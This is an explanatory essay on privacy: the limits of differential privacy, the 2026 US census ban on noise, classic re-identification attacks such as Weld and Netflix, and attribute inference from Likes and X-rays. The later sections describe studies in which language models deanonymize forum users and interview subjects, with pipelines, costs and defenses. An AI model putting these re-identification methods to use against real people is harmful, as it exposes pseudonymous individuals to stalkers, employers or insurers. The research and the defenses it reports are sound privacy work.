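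Differential privacy still makes any two tables that differ in one record hard to tell apart. But if the exact totals are public, the adversary can already rule out at least one table in each such pair. In the small example, adding a patient to one cell changes the totals. The nearest table with the same totals differs by one in all four cells, so the limit on the ratio of probabilities is e^(4ε). With 65,536 cells and ε = 0.1, the limit is about e^6,554, which is too large to be useful.

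The blog post *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* defends differential privacy against a version of this example. A company has already published the exact differences between the numbers of employees at its various salary levels. Ten people, including Alice, are at the lowest level. The company then publishes a noisy count for each level, and an adversary combines these counts with the old differences to find that the lowest level has exactly 10 people. The adversary still gets 10 if Alice is removed from the noisy counts, or even if the company publishes no noisy count for her level, because the old differences and the counts for the other levels are enough. The earlier exact release had already tied Alice's salary to everyone else's, so she loses nothing by letting the company use her record in the new one.

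This is a good answer to who is to blame, but the company still has to decide what to publish. If it remembers the old release, it can publish one noisy count and let readers work out the others from the known differences, so an adversary can't average out the noise. The post concedes that this requires knowing what adversaries know or what the company has previously published, and differential privacy was attractive partly because it didn't require this knowledge.

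### Exact totals in the US census

Exact totals sometimes have to be public. Machanavajjhala cites the US Supreme Court's 2002 census decision in *Utah v. Evans* as a legal reason, and adds that advertisers' contracts can entitle them to exact figures.

In the 2020 census, the Census Bureau used differential privacy for most of its tables but published each state's population exactly, because these numbers determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. It also published the exact number of housing units in each census block and the exact number of occupied group quarters of each type, such as prisons and student dormitories.

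The averaging attack needs almost as many exact equations as there are cells, and these totals provide far fewer. A state's population is a single equation covering millions of people. But the exact totals do narrow the guarantee. Utah's published population was 3,271,616. An adversary who somehow knew that the census had counted exactly 3,271,615 people there other than Bob could be certain that it had counted Bob too, and no finite ε limits that inference. The guarantee can apply only to comparisons between datasets with the same exact totals, so it can limit what the tables reveal about Bob's age or ethnicity, but not what Utah's total reveals about whether the census counted him.

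The Bureau originally planned to add more noise for 2030. *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* listed decisions the Bureau still had to make, including which formally private algorithm would add noise to each block's total population.

The US government changed course on June 4, 2026, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited "noise infusion" in all statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes coarsening (rounding, grouping or publishing ranges) the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the ban extends well beyond differential privacy, to synthetic data and record swapping. The Bureau has added noise of some kind to census data since 1990.

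As of August 2026, the Census Bureau planned to release a demonstration product for public comment in mid-2027. The Columbia Gorge News reported in June that the Bureau would test its final design in a dress rehearsal in 2028. Most details are still undecided. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) noted in September that the order doesn't identify which products it covers.

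A method that uses no randomness can't satisfy differential privacy unless it ignores the data. It always produces the same output from the same data, so if it uses the data at all, there must be some record whose addition changes the output, and the probability of the new output then jumps from 0 to 1. No finite ε allows this, so a 2030 census that complies with the order can't offer a differential privacy guarantee. The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to rounding, because a rounded count that can take k values distinguishes k datasets perfectly and has a discriminant of 1. Whether the rounding protects anyone depends on what the adversary knows, as it did for the two nurses on the hepatitis ward.

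The Census Bureau says the order responds to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and calls it a positive shift. But the Association of Public Data Users (APDU) argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that rounding often produces less accurate data than modern methods do, and that small places will lose the most. Kansas, for example, has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and the APDU warns that even county data may be hard to publish there. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, argues more generally in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing a tool doesn't remove the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

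Some officials also want to revisit the 2020 results. Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes a strategy document in which Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, discusses republishing them without differential privacy and without noncitizens. Exact tables for the same people would undo much of the protection the noise gave them, because an adversary could use the new tables instead.

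### Data from Bob and data about Bob

Kifer and Machanavajjhala used their examples to correct popular claims about differential privacy, in particular the claim that it makes no assumptions about how the data arise. They proposed testing any privacy definition by whether it can hide the evidence that a person took part in the process that generated the data. They argued that a single record can contain all the evidence about a person only if the records are independent. In the social network, much of the evidence of Bob's friendship with Alice lies in other people's friendships. In a 2012 follow-up paper, Kifer and Machanavajjhala went further and wrote that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth".

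Prateek Mittal takes the same view in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. He and his colleagues carried out an attack on data from Gowalla, a social network where people shared their locations. They inferred a user's location from differentially private answers using information about that user's friends. They proposed a stronger privacy definition that requires more noise when records depend on one another.

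Frank McSherry replied in a 2016 blog post, *Lunchtime for Data Privacy*, and in comments under Mittal's post. He mainly objects that these attacks leave the relative guarantee of differential privacy intact, however closely the records are related. In his terms, differential privacy protects the data that come *from* Bob, but not all data *about* Bob. If Bob's relatives give their DNA to a database, researchers may learn much about his genome even though he refused to take part. McSherry doubts that this violates Bob's privacy, and asks whether Bob has any right to suppress his relatives' contributions.

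According to Tschantz and colleagues, McSherry calls the stronger goal "forgettability", after the European Union's right to be forgotten, and objects that preventing all inferences about people would also prevent scientific progress. He also challenges his opponents to explain why forgettability should count as privacy. Tschantz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no work that had explicitly answered him.

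Their own contribution is to show exactly where the two sides disagree. Suppose Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease, and assume for simplicity that Byron has the disease if and only if Ada does. The survey publishes the number of cases with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. An adversary who knows nothing about either of them starts with a 50% probability that Ada has the disease. Her status changes the count by 2, because it affects both records, so the odds can change by a factor of up to e^0.2 and the probability can rise to at most 55%. If Ada were the only member of her family in the survey, it could rise to at most 52.5%.

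Differential privacy limits the effect of Ada's *answer* to the survey. If she gave a different answer, Byron's record would stay the same, and the effect on the output would remain within ε. This requires no assumption about families or genes, because one person's survey answer has no influence on anybody else's. If Ada had a different *status*, however, Byron's record would change too, and the effect could be twice as large as ε allows for one record.

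Tschantz and colleagues express this with the do operator from the theory of causation. Pr[O = o | D₁ = d] is the probability of output o among cases in which Ada's answer is d, and in those cases Byron's answer tends to be d too. Pr[O = o | do(D₁ = d)] is the probability of o if someone sets Ada's answer to d, leaving everything else alone. Differential privacy limits how much the second probability can change when d changes, whatever distribution the data come from. Both sides agree that it also limits how much the first can change if the records are independent or the adversary already knows every record except Ada's, but not in general.

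Protection against an adversary who knows all the other records doesn't guarantee protection against one who knows less, even though researchers often call the first adversary "strong". An adversary who already knows Byron's status learns nothing new about Ada from his record, while one who knows less can learn about her from both records. In the hospital example, someone who already knows how many other patients have cancer can work out Bob's attribute without the release, so the release helps only an adversary who doesn't know this.

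Both sides have made concessions. Tschantz and colleagues observe that the 2014 version of Kifer and Machanavajjhala's follow-up paper is more careful than the first paper. It says that some differentially private algorithms leak too much by a particular standard, one that limits how much the release may change an adversary's odds. McSherry suggested a new abstract for the paper by Mittal's team, stating that when records are correlated, differential privacy doesn't guarantee that nobody will learn "overly specific information about the participants". Mittal welcomed the distinction between the two kinds of secret, but thinks that correlated records are the normal case for social and genetic data. He also thinks that engineers often apply differential privacy without checking which kind of secret they need to protect.

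Mittal also acknowledges that his team's alternative assumes the database owner and the adversary both know exactly how strongly the records depend on each other, and that it considers only pairs of records. If the owner overestimates the dependence, the guarantee still holds but requires extra noise. The team left the problem of underestimates for future work. McSherry regards assumptions about independence as impossible to validate. In response to his questions about the experiments, Changchang Liu, one of Mittal's co-authors, explained that their measure shows some leakage even when ε is zero, because knowing how the records are related is itself informative. At ε = 0 the output can't depend on the data, so that part of the leakage can't come from the release.

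Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, describes problems with definitions that do make assumptions about the data. If one record can strongly influence the others, a definition that hides everything connected to that record may prevent anyone from learning general facts about the population. Definitions that assume the adversary has limited knowledge give no guarantee if the adversary knows more than assumed. The thesis suggests that this is probably why few people use them in practice.

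McSherry's reply works well for the smoker, for Bob's relatives and for the company with the old salary figures, because in each case the harmful inference would be possible without the person's record. The reply is less convincing for the social network. The extra 121 links exist because Bob befriended Alice, so they are consequences of something he did and not just facts about people like him. He can ask the operator to delete his record of the friendship, but the other links would remain.

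Tschantz and colleagues think their causal framework could handle this case. An operator could require that Bob's decision to join the network, and everything that follows from it, have only a limited effect on the release. They admit that social processes are hard to model accurately, and suggest requiring privacy under several models at once and overestimating the effects to be safe. This approach still relies on an assumption about how the data arise, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala said a guarantee for Bob would need.

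The two readings also suit different decisions. The causal guarantee helps Ada decide whether to join a survey, but it doesn't stop the survey from revealing something about people like her. To prevent that, she would also have to persuade other people to stay out, as Tschantz and colleagues point out.

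## Film ratings and anonymous accounts: re-identification from outside data

Both impossibility theorems rely on contrived examples, either a hint computed from the data or a distribution that ties Bob to thousands of strangers. But ordinary outside data, such as a list of voters, can be enough to identify someone. In the 1990s, the Group Insurance Commission, a Massachusetts agency, gave researchers state employees' hospital records with the names removed. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, used a voter list to look for the record of the state's governor, William Weld.

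Sweeney paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, where Weld lived. It listed each voter's name, birth date, sex and ZIP code, and the last three were also in the hospital records. Six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent his medical record to his office. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, quotes this account from the legal scholar Paul Ohm but disputes much of what people have concluded from it.

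Sweeney's method, called linkage, matches records in two datasets by the values they share. Here it led to re-identification, which means attaching a name or a known account to a record that had none. The shared values don't have to be demographic. Sweeney says in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that any unique combination of values found in both a named and an unnamed dataset can be enough to re-identify a record.

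Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations, while Weld's ZIP code had about 35,000 residents. Most combinations therefore belong to one person or nobody. Sweeney estimated that birth date, sex and ZIP code single out 87% of Americans. Barth-Jones cites a later estimate of 63%.

### k-anonymity

Sweeney proposed a defense called k-anonymity. The publisher divides the attributes into quasi-identifiers, which an adversary could find elsewhere (such as age and ZIP code), and sensitive attributes, which need protection (such as diagnoses). A release is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 others. Publishers usually achieve this by making the values coarser, for example by replacing the age 28 with "under 30" and the ZIP code 13012 with "130**".

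An adversary who knows Alice's age and ZIP code can then narrow her record down to a group of k or more, but no further. But if everyone in the group has cancer, the adversary learns that Alice has it without finding her record. A stricter version called ℓ-diversity therefore requires each group to contain a variety of sensitive values.

Both definitions assume that the publisher can list in advance what adversaries will know. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, show how this assumption fails when two hospitals publish data about some of the same patients. In their example, Alice is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has visited both hospitals. Her employer knows all this and finds her group in each table.

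| Release | Alice's group | Conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, k = 4 | Under 30, ZIP code 130** | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| Second hospital, k = 6 | Under 35, ZIP code 130** | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (2), cancer (2) |

Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns why she went. Each table satisfies k-anonymity and, on its own, leaves the employer with several possible conditions. But each hospital assumed an adversary couldn't learn about the diagnosis elsewhere, and the other hospital's table provided that information.

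Ganta and colleagues tested this composition attack on two census datasets, with occupation as the sensitive attribute. From each dataset they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and made each sample k-anonymous separately with k = 5. Comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. The second dataset has 247 occupations and the first has 14. This probably explains much of the difference, because two groups are less likely to share an occupation by chance when there are more occupations. In the second dataset, the attack narrowed the possible occupations to four or fewer for about 95% of people.

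Larger groups reduce the risk but make the data less useful. With k = 10 and ℓ = 5, the average person in the second dataset was in a group of about 450, and the attack still worked on a considerable share of people. It can work because two varied lists of occupations may have just one in common.

Differential privacy handles this case better. The two hospitals' ε values add up, just as they do when one hospital answers two questions, so Alice still has a guarantee even if the hospitals don't know about each other. But a third hospital would add its own ε, and nobody keeps a total across all the organisations that hold Alice's data.

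### A few film ratings

In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings from 480,189 subscribers, with dates but no names. The company told customers that they probably couldn't reliably identify even their own records, because it had published only a small sample and altered some of the data.

In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed that a stranger could re-identify people in anonymized film ratings. They argue that nobody can sort these ratings into quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes, because whatever an adversary happens to know about a person becomes an identifier for that person's record alone. For example, one of Alice's colleagues may know that she loved an obscure horror film, and another may know what she saw last weekend.

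If Netflix had treated every film as a quasi-identifier, each subscriber would have needed at least one other with identical entries for thousands of films, and coarsening the data that much would have made them useless for the contest. A shorter list of quasi-identifiers would have left Alice exposed to anyone who knew she had rated a film that wasn't on it.

The records are nearly unique because they are sparse. Each subscriber has rated only a small fraction of the films, usually including a few that hardly anyone else has seen. Narayanan and Shmatikov scored the similarity between subscribers from 0 to 1, using only which films they had rated and ignoring the ratings and dates. Most subscribers had a score of 0.5 or less with everyone else in the dataset.

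A few facts are then enough to identify Alice's record. Suppose every other subscriber's record agrees with at most one in ten of Alice's entries, and the adversary knows eight of her entries, picked at random. The chance that any one other record agrees with all eight is at most 0.1^8, or one in 100 million. Among 480,188 other subscribers, the expected number of false matches is therefore below 0.005. If Netflix had published ten times as many records, the adversary would have needed only one more entry to be equally sure.

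Real adversaries misremember ratings and dates, so the attack does not require an exact match. It gives each record a score, which rises for every film whose rating and date are close to what the adversary remembers. One wrong guess lowers the right record's score but does not exclude it. Films with fewer ratings count for more, because each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it. A film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.

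The attack then reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. This threshold matters because Netflix had published records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, and the person might not be among them. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the person's record and repeated the attack, it usually reported, correctly, that there was no match.

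| What the adversary knows | Subscribers it singles out |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings, 2 of them possibly wrong, with dates up to 14 days off | 99% |
| 2 ratings, with dates up to 3 days off | 68% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, 2 of them possibly wrong, no dates | 84% |

These results come from simulations in which the adversary knows part of the record itself, with errors added. To test real outside data, Narayanan and Shmatikov took the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb. They found matches for two, with gaps of about 28 and 15 standard deviations, while almost nobody else's gap exceeded 2. Nobody confirmed that the records belonged to those two users, and Narayanan and Shmatikov call this part of their study a proof of concept. But matches this strong are very unlikely to be coincidences. One of the records included ratings of political and religious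 films that the user had not posted publicly.

The alterations Netflix had mentioned made little difference. Narayanan and Shmatikov found two of their acquaintances in the data and compared the published ratings with the originals. Netflix had changed at most 1 of 306 ratings for one and 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier changes would have protected subscribers better but made the data less useful for the contest.

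Re-identification can also expose accounts that a person opens later. If Alice opens a new account under another name and mentions several films from her Netflix record, anyone who has linked that record to her can link the new account to her too.

### Matching ordinary text

The Netflix attack needs both datasets in tables with the same columns. Forum posts and interviews don't come in this form, so investigators used to go through them manually. Language models can now do much of this work.

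Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, first repeated the Netflix attack with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. They gave each model a noisy extract from one subscriber's ratings, a pool of 1,000 records and plain-language instructions. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original method. With four or more ratings, both models found it more than 90% of the time. The pool was far smaller than the full Netflix dataset, which made the task easier for every method.

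Ko and colleagues also gave a model with web access 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006. The researchers could corroborate ten of the model's identifications from public sources. They had chosen histories with many references to particular places, jobs or interests, so ten out of 40 is not an estimate of the rate for AOL users in general.

In the largest tests, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tried to identify the owners of accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, February 2026). To check the answers without exposing anyone who wanted to be anonymous, they chose 338 users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. A language model then searched the web for each user, using a summary of their posts.

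The attack correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and named nobody for nearly all the others. Its precision, the percentage of the names it gave that were correct, was 90%. Recall is the percentage of findable people that an attack correctly identifies.

Lermen and colleagues also applied the method to interviews in which 125 scientists told an AI interviewer how they use AI. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the interviews, had published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. In 33 of them, the scientists discussed their past research. The model named 11 people. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine to be right, rejecting two because the transcripts contradicted the named person's career. The exact number of correct names can't be known without confirmation from the scientists.

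When a language model uses web search, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. For a more controlled test, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner. A similarity search produced a shortlist, and other language models compared the candidates in more detail. The final stage gave each match a confidence score, so the adversary could discard doubtful ones.

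| Method | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|
| Netflix method, adapted | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 4.4% |
| Similarity search, then detailed comparison | 45.1% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which was limited to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, while the newer one could use almost anything in the text. In another test, both methods used only film reviews from Reddit discussions. Recall at 99% precision was 2.8% for the newer method and zero for the older one. The newer method's recall rose from 1.2% for users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts to 17.0% for those who had mentioned at least ten, so people who post more are much easier to find.

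Wen and Li (2026) have since extended these results in *AgentDoxx*. They examined all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, which also covers other professions, and found 43 verifiable matches (3.4%). They then wrote 822 artificial interviews using public facts about real people, so that they knew the right answers. The five best model set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three models without web access still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. All the people had publicly introduced themselves on Reddit, so the rates are weak evidence about the general population.

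Another method compares texts directly and needs no biographical profile. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, used language models to find texts by the same author among tens of thousands of candidates. The method's accuracy on anonymous peer reviews was well above chance. A reviewer could therefore be at risk of re-identification even if the reviews contain no personal facts.

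### Lower costs and the same information

Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each profile in their web-search tests. They note that language models mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but at a lower cost. If an investigator needed four hours per account and charged $50 an hour, investigating 10,000 accounts would cost $2 million. Attempting them all with the language model would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

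Most people who post under a pseudonym have relied on the assumption that no adversary would spend hours trying to find them. This was reasonable for someone with no determined enemies, but finding them was always possible because the clues were already in their posts. The assumption becomes false when searching takes less effort, even if the adversary has no new information about them.

Encryption also depends on assumptions about effort, but its designers can choose keys so long that guessing one is hopeless even after computers become much faster. A forum account protected by the few hours of reading needed to identify its owner has no such margin. The posts also stay online, so an account that took too much work to investigate in 2020 may be easy to investigate now. European law also considers effort, because its test of anonymity depends on who could realistically identify someone.

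Cheap searches don't help much when posts lack identifying details. Lermen and colleagues identified only 9 of 36 people on a Reddit forum about software careers. They think this is probably because many of the posts discussed generic topics and never mentioned an employer or a project.

Model providers could try to block such searches, but each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking. Providers also can't monitor how people use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In the blog post *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen considers restricting data access the most effective short-term measure, for example by limiting how many profiles a program can download from a platform.

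### Rewriting the text

The usual way to anonymise text is to remove names, dates and other listed identifiers. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested this method on 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which an earlier attack had pointed to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They compared it with their own method, AURA, and with differentially private rewriting, which replaces words at random. They then used three models to try to identify the people, and another to check how much useful information an analyst could still recover.

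| Defense | People re-identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removing listed identifiers | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 per token | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

AURA uses a language model with web access to look for details that could identify a particular person, then rewrites the passages that contain them. Because it doesn't rely on one fixed list, it addresses the problem Narayanan and Shmatikov identified, that different facts identify different people. But its protection depends on the model finding every detail that a later adversary could use, and Li and colleagues state that it offers no formal guarantee.

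Differentially private rewriting does have a privacy guarantee, but it is weak for a whole interview because the ε values of the tokens (words or parts of words) add up. At ε = 10 per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a total ε of 10,000, far too large to limit what an adversary can learn. Yet even this setting makes the text useless.

Wen and Li tested several defenses on 143 of their artificial interviews, in each of which at least one model had already identified the person. After they masked the names, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with false ones worked better, reducing the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. However, some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right candidate, much as the Netflix attack still works when a few ratings are wrong.

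Telling the models not to identify anyone reduced the rate further, to 21.6%. The instruction protects people only from users who leave it in place. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search.

Rewriting texts to disguise their author also has a composition problem. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) tested a method that rewrites each text separately and found that authors became much easier to recognise as the number of texts per account grew. The paper proposes choosing the rewritten versions together so that the whole set reveals less about the author.

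### How common real attacks are

Barth-Jones argues that the Weld case has made re-identification look easier than it is. The voter roll listed 54,805 people, about 55% of Cambridge's population. Weld was the only man on the roll with his birth date and ZIP code, but an unlisted man could have shared both. Based on the 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code at the 2000 census, Barth-Jones calculates only a 62% chance that no other man there had Weld's birthday.

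This figure understates what the roll could show, because it includes registered men whom the roll had already ruled out. About 35% of the city's adults were not on the roll. If the same was true of these men, about 61 of them were unlisted. The probability that none of the 61 shared Weld's birthday would then be (364/365)^61, or about 85%, which makes the match good evidence but not proof.

Barth-Jones also points out that the voter roll was unnecessary. Weld had collapsed in public at a graduation ceremony, and newspapers reported the date, the hospital, some of the tests and the diagnosis. Anyone could have found his record from these facts. Most patients are not in the news, so his case is weak evidence of how easily a stranger could find their records. But an employer or relative may know similar details about an ordinary patient, and those details could reveal the patient's record.

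*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) looked for attacks that had really taken place. It found only six on health data, mostly by researchers trying to prove that re-identification was possible. Only one involved data that met a recognised de-identification standard, such as the rules under the US health privacy law HIPAA, and it re-identified about 13 people in every 100,000. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* summarises this evidence.

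This is useful evidence that proper de-identification used to work much better than just deleting names. It is weaker evidence that attacks are rare, because the review could count only published attacks, and a stalker or an insurer has no reason to publish. The review also predates the language models. In a 2015 correction, El Emam and colleagues disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all of them did paid consulting on de-identification.

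The clinical-text paper recommends keeping health data in a secure environment where approved researchers can't bring in other datasets. This restricts the adversary instead of the data. It prevents the kind of linkage Sweeney carried out, but a researcher who already knows a patient could still recognize them.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News users were probably easier to find than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn page don't much care about anonymity. They expect recall to be lower for more careful users, but see no reason why the attack should name the wrong person more often. Whether it does depends on how reliable the confidence scores are. In Wen and Li's tests, one model's most confident answers were right 99% of the time with web access, but only 55% without it.

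Most of the tests also assumed there was a match to find. Suppose an employer looks for the forum accounts of 10,000 employees, but only 100 of them have one. The attack finds the right account for 45% of those who have one and picks a wrong account for 1%. It also picks an account for 1% of those who have none. The employer gets 45 correct matches and 100 wrong ones, so only 31% of the matches are correct. If all 10,000 employees had accounts, about 98% of the matches would be correct.

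In general, let π be the share of people who have a match, r the recall, w the rate of wrong matches among those people, and f the rate of false matches among everyone else. Then

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f).

The employer could keep only the most confident matches, which lowers f but also r. Lermen and colleagues studied this trade-off with Reddit accounts whose histories they split in two. They estimate that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still find at least 9% of those users at 90% precision.

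By the formula, this requires f to be no more than about one in a million. But Lermen and colleagues measured f on only about 5,000 users without a match, so the estimate must depend on there being no false matches among them. If f were actually 3 in 5,000, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false matches, and precision would be only about 1.5%. They present the wider conclusion as a conjecture and warn that the estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

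A low base rate therefore protects people mainly from mass searches. It protects Alice much less from her employer, who already knows that she visited both hospitals and only has to find her in the tables. It also does not protect people who are wrongly identified in a mass search. In the employer's search, 99 people without an account would be blamed for someone else's posts.

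## Likes, X-rays and writing: inference from features that seem unrelated

If a hospital deletes the diagnosis column from its tables to protect against attacks, an adversary who finds Alice's record can still see her age, postcode, prescriptions and appointment dates. Her illness affects many of the other columns, so the adversary may be able to infer it from them. Working out a sensitive fact about a person from other facts is called attribute inference, and a column that helps with this is called a proxy.

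Each proxy can be very weak. Suppose 5% of patients have a certain condition, so the odds that Alice has it are 1 to 19. The adversary knows twenty facts about her, each 1.3 times as likely for a patient with the condition as for one without it. One such fact raises the probability only from 5% to 6.4%. But if the facts are independent of one another, both among patients with the condition and among those without it, the factors multiply:

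odds after twenty clues = (1/19) × 1.3^20 ≈ (1/19) × 190 ≈ 10.

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of about 91%.

Real clues are rarely independent. A patient who takes one heart drug probably takes another, so the second prescription adds little information. The table shows what happens if some of the twenty clues always occur together, so that each group counts as one clue.

| How the twenty clues are related | Factor | Probability |
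|---|---|---|
| All independent | 190 | 91% |
| Ten pairs | 13.8 | 42% |
| Five groups of four | 3.7 | 16% |
| One group of twenty | 1.3 | 6.4% |

Clues that point the other way also weaken the inference. If ten further independent clues each divide the odds by 1.3, the probability falls from 91% to 42%.

Dependence between clues makes the adversary less accurate but not necessarily less dangerous. Suppose twenty clues fall into five groups of four dependent clues. An insurer who wrongly treats all twenty as independent can be 91% sure that each person in a group has the condition when only 16% of them do.

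### Facebook Likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested how much people's Facebook Likes reveal about them. Users click Like to endorse pages about things such as music, products and restaurants. The researchers studied 58,466 American volunteers and 55,814 different Likes. They compressed each person's Likes into at most 100 numbers, then used regression to predict facts taken from profiles, profile pictures and surveys.

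The study measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model correctly ranks two people, one from each group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Groups | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 0.95 |
| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Gay and straight women | 0.75 |
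| Users whose parents separated before they were 21, and others | 0.60 |

Even with an AUC of 0.88, most of the men the model flags as gay can be straight, because only 4.3% of the men in the study had profiles indicating that they were gay. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an adversary who sets the threshold low enough to flag half of the gay men will also flag about 5% of the straight men. About two thirds of the flagged men will then be straight.

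Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages. The predictions relied mostly on popular but only moderately informative pages, such as Britney Spears's. Deleting the explicit pages, the closest equivalent of a sensitive column, would therefore have hidden nothing about the rest of the gay users.

Even one random Like gave better predictions than chance, and further Likes helped less and less. Dependence between Likes is probably part of the reason, although accuracy would level off near its maximum anyway. Personality was harder to predict than group membership. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites two later meta-analyses in which digital traces typically correlated with personality scores at 0.3 to 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people.

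### X-rays

A publisher could read a list of Likes and reasonably guess which ones are revealing, but this doesn't work for medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists widely believed was almost impossible. The study treats race as a social category, not a biological one. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from datasets the networks had not trained on, and 0.81 on mammograms.

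The researchers then looked for the feature responsible. They first tried predicting race without the images, using only characteristics that might differ between groups.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these was nearly as predictive as the images. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, which mainly show bone, left the AUC at about 0.95. The networks did equally well on patients with no diagnosed abnormality. When the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and a single square usually worked almost as well as the whole image. Some networks still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

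These failures don't rule out a simple explanation. The AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained a network on data with equal rates of disease across groups, so disease may contribute. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a similar study of heart ultrasound videos, in which the models predicted age and sex well but not race. Their race predictions also transferred poorly between hospitals and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups. Ultrasound may contain less information about race than X-rays do. But a network that infers race through disease or age still infers it, at least in hospitals where the same differences exist.

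Networks can also learn features that reveal race without being trained to predict it. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, took a network trained to detect disease, froze everything except its final layer and retrained that layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86, so the features learned for diagnosis already contained much of the information needed to predict race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

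Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image datasets include patients' self-reported race when possible. Deleting the race column can't stop a diagnostic model from using race, and it makes it harder to check whether the model works equally well for every group.

### Writing and advertisements

The studies of Likes and X-rays needed thousands of labelled examples to train their models. Language models removed this requirement. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave existing models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, income and location. In one illustrative comment, the writer mentions waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this kind of turn.

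GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The researchers made the answer key themselves by reading the profiles, and kept only answers they were at least quite certain of. The result therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. It leaves out attributes those readers couldn't work out, so the rate for all Reddit users would probably be lower.

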